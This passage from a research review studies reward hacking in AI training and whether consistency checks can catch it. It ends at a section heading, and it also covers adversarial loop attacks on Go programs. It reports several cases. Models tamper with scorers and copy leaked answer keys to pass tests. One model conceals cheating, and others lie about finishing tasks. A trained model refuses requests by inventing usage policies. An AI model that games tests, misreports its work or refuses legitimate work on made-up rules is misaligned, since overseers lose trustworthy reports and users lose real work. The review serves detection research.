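Zhang's result supports the view that hacks begin as mistakes models make before training, which the reward then fails to eliminate. Other experiments suggest that training amplifies hacks. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a language model acting as judge gave answers too much credit for their openings. By the end of training, 94% of the answers consisted only of "Thought Process:". In another, Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained a hack. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack.

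Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose another factor, the number of problems the same hack works on.

They start from a known mathematical result that favours inheritance. RLVR often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the probability of each answer is

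new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted answer has a reward of 1, so training multiplies all of them by the same factor, right or wrong. It changes how often the model gives an accepted answer but not the mix of accepted answers.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 5% of the time, and other answers 55% of the time. If the factor is 20, multiplying the two accepted figures by it and rescaling the total to 100% gives 84%, 10% and 6%. The accepted wrong answer is now twice as common, but it still makes up one in nine accepted answers. A researcher would therefore report amplification after counting hacks, but inheritance after measuring their share of rewarded answers.

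Real training departs from this ideal because it moves in small steps, often with little or no penalty. Even on a single problem, when two answers earn the same reward, the more common one tends to grow at the other's expense. Rad and colleagues call this pattern winner-take-all. They derived it for correct answers, but training treats a wrong answer as correct if the verifier always accepts it. If the model already prefers that wrong answer to the right one, training can make the model give it almost every time, which is the most direct way a flawed reward becomes a repeated error.

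The other departure comes from shared parameters. A neural network uses the same parameters, or weights, for every problem, so adjusting them for one problem also changes its answers to others. Suppose a wrong answer is equally likely on every problem, and half of all attempts earn reward. Training on a problem where the wrong answer is rewarded makes that answer more likely, because it earns more than average there. Training on a problem where it is not rewarded makes it less likely by the same amount. If the answer is rewarded on 10% of problems, the decreases outnumber the increases nine to one and it becomes less likely overall, whereas at 90% it becomes more likely, even on the problems where it earns nothing.

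In this simplified case, an answer becomes more common when the share of problems on which it earns reward is higher than the model's current rate of earning reward. The model's rate rises during training, so the same answer may become more common early and less common later. Li and colleagues caution that this is only one of the ways problems influence each other, and that the rest are about as large in their experiment.

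### One wrong answer on 64 problems

The experiment tested the idea on the 64 multiplication problems that pair two numbers from 2 to 9. There were only 100 possible answers, 00 to 99, so the exact probability of each one could be calculated. The model had only about 100,000 parameters and answered correctly 44% of the time before reinforcement learning. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer.

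The researchers kept the number of false positives fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one. The settings ranged from a different accepted wrong answer for each of the 64 problems to the same one for all of them. The researchers measured the hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over the problems. It was 0.128 before reinforcement learning.

| Each accepted wrong answer works on | Hack fraction after training | Accuracy |
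|---|---|---|
| One problem | 0.025 | 97.4% |
| All 64 problems | 0.160 | 84.0% |

The model ended up preferring the accepted wrong answer to the right one on 16% of the 64 problems when they all had the same accepted wrong answer, and on 2% when each had its own. To confirm that shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem a separate copy of the network. The number of problems with the same wrong answer then made almost no difference.

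The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is much less certain than the contrast between 0.025 and 0.160. The 0.160 figure averages ten runs with different random seeds, which ended between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median was 0.11, slightly below the starting point, and one extreme run pulled up the average. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also strongly affected the results.

| Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, one problem | Change in hack fraction, all 64 |
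|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 (used above) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

In every row, hacking ends higher when all the problems accept the same wrong answer. The learning rate affects whether it ends above or below its starting level. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared wrong answer encourages hacking, but it doesn't show whether training in general amplifies or suppresses hacks.

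The researchers also planted both kinds of false positive in the same verifier and repaired one kind at a time. Each repair removed the same number of errors, so a tester who only counted the verifier's mistakes would have rated the two as equally useful. But removing the one wrong answer that the verifier accepted everywhere gave 98.7% accuracy, while removing the 64 separate ones gave 90.9%. At the 0.003 learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points.

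Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies could disagree because some hacks are shared across problems and others are not. Zhang's leaks were specific to each programming problem, whereas the hack in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment edited the test file, which works on any problem. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured sharing in those experiments. Another caveat is that earlier training planted the multiplication model's hacks, so the model did not discover them itself.

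The experiment shows that a flawed reward can make an error repeat across problems, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the repeated errors satisfy any consistency rules. None of the wrong answers they used was the product of any of the 64 pairs, so 17 could have been one of them. A model that always answered 17 would pass a test that swaps the two factors, since it would give the same answer to 6 × 8 and 8 × 6. But it would also answer 17 to 6 × 9, so it would fail a test that checks whether a larger factor gives a larger product.

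A rule that compares different problems easily catches the same wrong answer on every problem, but a wrong method would be harder to catch. The program that computes 5x instead of 3x gives different answers to different inputs, and all of them fit the linearity rule. Shared weights might help such a method spread in the same way if a verifier accepted its results on most problems, but an experiment in which a shared error is always one identical answer can't test this.

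### What the training record leaves out

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed what developers could learn about accepted errors from the record of training, assuming a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a larger share strengthens the push towards more hacks. Learning to give right answers can reinforce or oppose this push, depending on whether the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour hacks.

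Neither effect is visible in the record. Suppose that every accepted answer is right in one case and some are wrong in another, but the problems, answers and verifier decisions are identical. Training then proceeds identically, so no monitor that uses only the record can distinguish the cases, however complete the record is. Moya and colleagues therefore propose auditing some accepted answers to find out whether they are right, which adds information from outside the record. A consistency check also adds outside information, but it can reveal only the hacks that break its rule.

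## Which reward hacks contradict themselves and which do not

How useful consistency checks are against reward hacking depends on what real hacks look like. Researchers have documented hacks in programming, logic puzzles, contract review and creative writing. For each hack, we can ask whether it recurs when the model attempts the task again, whether it stops working when a tester changes something that should make no difference, and whether the model's account of its work contradicts what it did.

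### Hacks that recur on the same task

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated in tests by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers. METR found hacks in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacks were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 hacked in every run of one of those tasks.

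*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a task on which METR saw almost 100% hacking. The model has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while still producing almost the same weights. The scorer compares the new weights with a reference set, so a script can copy that set and skip the training.

METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, although those tasks may also have been harder. An average across many tasks therefore says little about whether a hack is repeatable. A rate of 0.7% could come from a hack that appears at random, or from one that appears every time on a handful of tasks. Where every run cheats, repeated sampling gives little warning. (METR counted runs that contained a hack, and the hacks need not have been identical.)

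Telling o3 not to cheat did not reduce its rate of hacking on Optimize LLM Foundry, a RE-Bench task. Its opening plan was a hack in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. The increase amounts to only three runs, so it doesn't show that asking for the intended methods made hacking more likely.

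Later models also cheat often on some tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of METR's runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. These percentages are not comparable because the first measures how often a model tried to cheat and the second measures how many successes came from cheating.

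Hacking can be common enough to make a capability score almost meaningless. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. No public model METR had tested this way had cheated more often.

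The behaviour occurs in models from more than one developer and in tasks other than programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some of which involved no code. All the models exploited flaws in the task specification, and Grok 4 did so most.

ImpossibleBench tries to make hacking easier to count by setting programming tasks with contradictory requirements, so that a pass is a sign of cheating. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* objects that such tasks may not reveal how models behave on real problems, but it also reports that models hacked on realistic problems that were hard but solvable. Rogero describes comparisons between models as mixed. More capable models cheated more on ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models, while SpecBench found less hacking among more capable models.

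### Answers that depend on the test

A hack can have a high rate on one task and still be easy to expose. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and it can see that the test uses the list 3, 1, 2. It could write a program that returns 1, 2, 3 for that list and nothing useful for any other. The program would pass that test every time, but one new list would expose it.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used hidden tests of this sort and a language model judge to look for hacks in programming tasks. The hidden tests added very little because the judge already caught the unambiguous cases. That is plausible for hard-coded answers, since anyone who reads the program can see them.

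*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a reward hack that produced answers that looked fine. Wahi's agents reviewed commercial contracts, and in early tests they could open files left over from previous evaluations. They found the expected answers in the old results and copied them word for word, scoring 100% on a set of 47 cases. Without the files or any tools, the same system scored 68.1%, or 32 cases. Rerunning an unchanged test usually moved the result by one case at most, so chance can't explain the difference. Losing the tools may have hurt honest work too, but one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would output the expected text. Across six sets of cases, the runs with the leak all scored 100%, and the runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

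The copied answers gave the false impression that the agents could do the work. A consistency check on those answers would have found almost nothing, because they were as correct as the key. The exception was a case with a faulty key, which listed a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal breach of policy. No honest reading of a contract produces that answer, so Wahi noticed the leak when the cheating agents gave it. A tester without the key might also have noticed that the agents flagged a full stop in one contract but accepted identical ones elsewhere.

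Some of o3's hacks contradicted themselves in a similar way. In one METR task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. When the scorer ran the program, it found the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned that, and disabled a step the scorer needed to measure time correctly. Outside the scorer, the program did the real calculation. Its output could therefore be right in both settings, but on the same input it would appear to finish almost instantly inside the scorer and take an ordinary amount of time outside it. In another task, o3 redefined equality between results so that its output matched whatever the scorer compared it with. Comparing the output with two different reference answers would have exposed this, since one output can't equal both.

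### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduces a changed-task test for puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model must find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the rule gives every train in the puzzle the right direction. A model can pass this check without finding any pattern, by answering "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on.

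Their test works as follows:

1. The model answers the puzzle once.
2. The ordinary verifier checks the answer against the original trains.
3. The researchers give every train and car a new name but leave colours, lengths and other properties alone.
4. They check the same answer against the renamed puzzle.

A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the one with new names. The table shows results for 1,000 puzzles, split into an easier and a harder half. The last column gives the share of the hardest 250 puzzles that each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

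| Model | Shortcuts, easier half | Shortcuts, harder half | Hardest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without verifiable rewards took a shortcut. They presumed this classification for OpenAI's models, whose training the company has not described. The two OLMo models make a better comparison. OLMo 3.1 had the same training as OLMo 3 plus more reinforcement learning, and only OLMo 3.1 took shortcuts.

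The researchers also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the ordinary verifier as its reward and one with the renaming test. With the ordinary verifier, the model's ordinary score and its score after renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming test, the gap stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the flawed verifier caused the shortcuts, at least in a model of that size on that type of puzzle.

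The test catches these hacks because it renames the puzzle but keeps the model's original answer. If the researchers had instead asked for a fresh answer to the renamed puzzle, the model could have listed the new names and passed again. The two lists would even match once the names were translated, so comparing them would not have exposed the hack.

The renaming test also targets just one shortcut, which is listing the examples by name. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths, and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still be a list of examples, but it would survive the renaming because it contains no names. Helff and colleagues did not report any such answers. They did find GPT-5 disguising a list as a rule by writing that a train goes east if it has this named car or that one, which renaming the cars exposed. Each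 model answered each puzzle only once, so the results don't show how often a model would repeat a shortcut on the same puzzle.

### When the account and the conduct disagree

After o3 planned one of its hacks, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no 10 times out of 10. Models also say in general terms that they would never cheat. A tester who compared these statements with the model's behavior would find a contradiction without knowing the right answer to the task.

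The contradiction appears only if somebody asks o3 whether its hack follows the user's intention, because o3 was open about what it was doing. A comment in its graphics program described the copied answer as a "shortcut path". On some other tasks, it reliably judged that its hacks did follow the user's intention, so what it said matched what it did. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. These rationales often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, which is misleading but doesn't contradict what the model did.

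Other models misreport their work. The Decoder writes that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal it. Rogero describes a study by the research group Transluce that searched real programming sessions for models that lied about having completed a task or weakened the checks on them. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Comparing a model's report with the record of its actions can expose such lies if the record is complete and someone can interpret it.

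### Answers shaped to persuade the grader

When a person or a language model grades answers, a wrong answer can earn reward by being convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this with human evaluators. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

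One model was trained to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to check the answer and could consult the story. A second model wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. This model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. The evaluators earned more money when they were right.

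| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

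Training also removed contradictions that had exposed wrong answers. Before training, a model might start by defending answer A and end by defending B. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, though still untrue, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Similarly, wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. New tests help much less when their author thinks like the grader the model trained against.

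The study has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The model in training saw versions cut so short that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, whose task descriptions were also cut short in about a third of cases.

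So Wen and colleagues' results are weak evidence about ordinary training, where a model can usually get more reward by being right. They are more informative about cases where neither the model nor the grader can work out the answer. This condition was unintended, but it resembles what people would face when grading work beyond their abilities.

Chandna and colleagues also found that with the original set-up, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. If a tester swaps the two options, a model that always picks B will argue for the opposite answer. The two arguments would contradict each other, even if each was internally consistent. Neither team reports this test, though it would probably have exposed most of the guessing.

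### Errors that also persuade other judges

Later experiments have replaced the human evaluators with language models. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school math problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the ones it accepted. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct, according to a key used only for measurement, stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

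Judges that had played no part in training also accepted more of the wrong answers after training than before. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Even a panel that required three different model families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

The judges were strong enough to solve the problems. The training model's own judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. Seeing a plausible answer first apparently influenced the judge's own calculation.

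The more answers a model gets wrong, the more undeserved approval it can gain from the judge. A model that is right 20% of the time can gain at most 80 percentage points, and this one gained 74. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. On a variant where it could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points.

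Zhou did not test whether the wrong answers obeyed rules of arithmetic. For example, doubling every price in a problem should double the bill, and an answer that merely looks plausible might fail that check. The experiment shows that training can produce errors that several judges share, but it leaves open whether a consistency check could catch them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that reasoned before scoring. The model learned a hack with an obvious pattern. It refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then assessed its own refusal as appropriate. On a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model beat the comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

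A person would notice within a few answers that the model was not writing any stories. But each answer is internally consistent, because the refusal follows from the invented policy and the model endorses the refusal in its self-assessment. Asking the model to state its policy in separate conversations might produce contradictions, because it makes up a policy to suit each request. A grader who reads each answer alone would still miss them.

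In Wahi's contract-review example, the judge favoured certain technical terms, and the system that rewrote the agents' instructions exploited this by making every explanation start with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agents became no better at finding problems in contracts. Because the passage was the same every time and suited any contract, rerunning the task or changing the contract would not expose the hack.

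### What the hack depends on

Specification gaming therefore produces both errors that break under a simple change and errors that survive it. The table compares the main cases.

| Hack | Same task again | Changed task | Model's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 exploits the scorer | Every run of one task, 0.7% of HCAST runs | Timing or a second reference answer should expose some hacks | Often open, and sometimes admits breaking the user's intention |
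| Agents copy the answer key | The same steps recurred | Score falls without the files | Recorded reasoning admits it |
| Models list trains by name | Not measured | Fails after renaming | Sometimes disguises the list as a rule |
| Model guesses an answer and argues for it | Same letter about 98% of the time | Swapping the options should expose it | Argument supports the wrong answer |
| Wrong mathematics persuades the judge | Not measured | Persuades other judges, but arithmetic rules untested | Presents the answer as correct |
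| Model invents a usage policy | Same pattern | Pattern adapts to each request | Defends the refusal |
| Agents use the judge's favourite terms | Every explanation | Suits any contract | Claims better reasoning than it has |

Whether a reward hack contradicts itself depends mostly on whether it exploits a flaw in one test or in the grader's judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between hacks that exploit the grader's blind spots and hacks that tamper with tests, tools and files. If an answer relies on a leaked file or a train's name, a tester can remove that file or name without changing the real task and check whether the answer changes. But a grader who is swayed by confident arguments will be swayed on the next question too, and so will the next grader if they share that weakness.

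This distinction is a good guide to which check to try, but it doesn't guarantee that persuasive answers are coherent. The model that always picked the same letter probably kept contradicting itself because its grader saw one answer at a time.

A flaw in one test can also spread beyond it. A software bug had marked some of Wahi's contracts as acceptable even though human reviewers had found violations in them. One lacked compulsory tax clauses, and the agent was penalised for pointing this out. The system that rewrote the agent's instructions then deleted the rules about tax to raise the score. An agent with those instructions could overlook the same omission in every contract, give the same verdict each time, and describe its instructions accurately. Its verdicts would not reveal the original mistake, which was in a label that none of them mentions.

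## A consistent blunder with a correct reward

The hacks described so far exploit a reward or grader that accepts the wrong thing. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself earns its reward by winning, and the rules determine who won. Superhuman Go programs still share a severe error that recurs from game to game.

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The programs misjudge groups that form a closed loop.

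### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it refines both by searching ahead, as Leela does in chess. Its search is counted in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo:

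1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so that it exploits KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Once it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a stronger version of KataGo, and later give KataGo more search.

The first attacker won on a scoring technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked such passes and trained another attacker, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The new attacker discovered the loops. The table shows its results against the ordinary KataGo, without the block on passing.

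| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker plays badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

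In a typical game, the attacker places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began its encirclement at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of a game, then collapsed, often one move before the capture.

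People can do this too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, the strongest program available on the KGS server. He won again after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

Other Go programs make the same error as KataGo. Without further training, the attacker beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. These rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. People have since used loops to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

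### Three attempted repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from loop positions. The retrained program learned to beat the original attacker. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. The table shows their results when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

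| Defence | New attacker won |
|---|---|
| Loop positions in KataGo's training, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used loops. In the nine-round defence, the program quickly learned to beat each attacker at least 95% of the time with moderate search, but the next attacker could usually beat it again, at least when the program searched little. The loops differed in size, position and what lay inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, since an amateur can defend against every such loop by capturing the small group inside it.

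One possible cause is KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and so might judge a large group from local pieces and miss the overall shape. To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it only on its own games. The transformer played at about the level of the best humans and still lost to loops. The error therefore does not require a convolutional network, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

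The May 2024 network is the latest they attacked. Wu's comments suggest that retraining works slowly because what the network learns has to spread backwards from the capture, one position at a time. Writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he said that one retrained network had improved mostly in positions a few moves from the capture and was "probably still quite exploitable". Go Magic's undated interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups among the weaknesses of Go programs. Neither source gives a win rate against a 2025 or 2026 network, so it remains uncertain how easily a new attacker would beat current programs.

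### Why loops might confuse the network

The experiments establish that the loop itself matters. Tseng and colleagues built a small-board position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, their transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

Wang and colleagues made similar changes to positions for KataGo. Breaking the loop left the best move and the safety of every group unchanged, but KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. They also found a few parts of the network whose activity changed sharply when the loop was broken, but not when a stone was moved with the loop already broken. Retraining on loop positions changed the same parts.

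The explanation for the network's error is still a hypothesis. An online discussion, *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, suggests that the network learned a simple way of examining a group without recording which points it has already covered. A procedure that counts liberties by moving from stone to stone would stop at the ends of a line or a branching shape. On a loop, it would return to where it started and might count the same liberties again, so a group with three liberties could appear to have six. Keeping a record would prevent this but requires more memory. The discussion gives no direct evidence that KataGo's network works this way.

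Such a shortcut could survive because large loops are rare in ordinary play. Even when a loop does appear, self-play could hide the mistake, because the network learns to predict who wins when the program plays both sides. If neither side sees that the loop is vulnerable, its owner may go on to win, and the network learns that the position was good. The result is correct but misleading about what a better opponent could have done.

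*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) looked for this effect with an oracle, a program that knows the true result of each position. It counted self-play positions in which the player to move would lose against perfect play but went on to win. The results suggest that such misleading training data exists, though an extra training signal did not always reduce it. This makes the explanation plausible for Go but doesn't show that misleading data caused the loop error.

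Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, mainly because they ruled out the convolutional network. Playing against an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar strategies. Training otherwise similar programs against a wider range of opponents would test this directly.

In the nine-round defence, 18% of training games were against a loop attacker, and the program still failed on new variations, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the failure. The program seems to have learned particular loops without learning the general rule that people pick up easily.

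Vulnerability to loop attackers appeared early in both the transformer and a convolutional program trained for comparison, and it showed no sign of falling as the programs grew stronger. However, a program that loses to these attackers more often does not necessarily judge loops worse. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early version of KataGo often escaped a related trap because it played many unnecessary defensive moves, apparently without detecting the danger.

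### Which checks would have found the error

Rotating the board exposed contradictions in chess engines, but it would probably have revealed little here, because a loop is still a loop when rotated. KataGo also averages its network's move suggestions over rotations and reflections by default, and the attack still works. The conclusion about rotation is an inference, since neither team reports separate evaluations of a loop position and its rotations.

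Playing the recommended move and comparing KataGo's estimated chance of winning before and after it would not have caught the blunder in time. If KataGo gives 99% both times, it passes the check, even if both estimates should be close to zero. The check would catch the error when the estimate drops suddenly near the end, but by then it is usually too late to save the loop.

Comparing estimates across many moves is more promising. In a game without chance, a winning position stays winning as long as the winner plays correctly, whatever the opponent does. If KataGo's estimated chance of winning falls from 99% to almost nothing while it plays its own recommended moves, either an estimate or a move must have been wrong.

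But someone has to produce a game in which the collapse happens. Go players had used KataGo as a partner and analysis tool since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before. A tester who watched only KataGo's games against itself might have seen many loops survive to the end, because both sides would have had the same blind spot.

Comparing shallow with deep search would have caught some cases. For the small-board position, raising the search from 512 to 2,048 visits cut White's estimated chance of winning from 79.9% to 6.5%. In a set of ten positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them at 500,000 visits. But the attacker learned to set deeper traps against stronger search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with 1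 billion visits.

The one-stone swap gives the clearest contradiction, because the two positions should receive nearly the same evaluation. But a tester can find that swap only by suspecting that loops matter or by searching through many changes that should barely affect the evaluation.

### Adding stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already run such a search in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They took positions from recorded games and added one or two meaningless stones, which they defined as worth no more to their owner than passing. They looked for cases where the program judged the original position correctly but badly misjudged the altered one. People often can't judge such positions, so the researchers used KataGo with 800 visits as the referee. They also gave it the best move from the original position as a hint, in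 case the added stones misled it too.

The tests ran KataGo at 50 visits on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, had played against itself. In 58% of the games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was off by 50 percentage points or more in at least one altered position. In 68%, there was at least one where it chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by that much. These results, like those of the genetic search in chess, are worst cases rather than typical ones.

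Three amateur players examined 100 altered positions from across the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after discussion. They could confirm every losing move that a network chose without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search, which tended to be subtler.

The network often chose wrong moves because it relied too heavily on the most recent move, which was one of the added stones. Lan and colleagues averaged its suggestions with those it gave when the same moves appeared in a different order. When KataGo played without search, this reduced the share of games in which one added stone could make it choose a wrong move from 84% to 58%.

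Many of these errors therefore disappear when a tester removes or reorders something irrelevant, so consistency checks are well suited to catching them. But the loop error depends on a lasting feature of the position, so adding a stone elsewhere probably wouldn't remove it. The referee could also have shared the error, since KataGo lost almost every game to the loop attacker even with five times as much search. The loop attacker also reaches its positions through ordinary legal moves, whereas Lan and colleagues could not steer a real game into the positions they found.

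### Separating a gap in experience from a reward hack

KataGo makes the loop error repeatedly, and the error passes several natural checks, but unlike a reward hack it earns KataGo no reward. KataGo loses when an opponent exploits the error, but this rarely happens in ordinary self-play. A consistent error can therefore persist under a correct reward if training rarely exposes it, so finding one does not prove reward hacking.

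Tseng and colleagues ran into a problem with a reward in the same project. While training one attacker, they scored any game that reached a move limit by the position at that point. The attacker learned to prolong many games to the limit, and the researchers worried that it could win some that it would have lost if play had continued. They changed the rule to count such games as losses, and the share reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%, then to zero with a heavier penalty.

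Changing the reward stopped the stalling, but it wouldn't fix the loop error in the same way, because KataGo's reward for winning was already correct. Training on more loops only partly helped. A tester who sees only the repeated mistake can't tell whether the reward or the training examples caused it. Finding out takes an experiment that changes one while keeping the other the same.

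## Whether errors become more consistent as models improve

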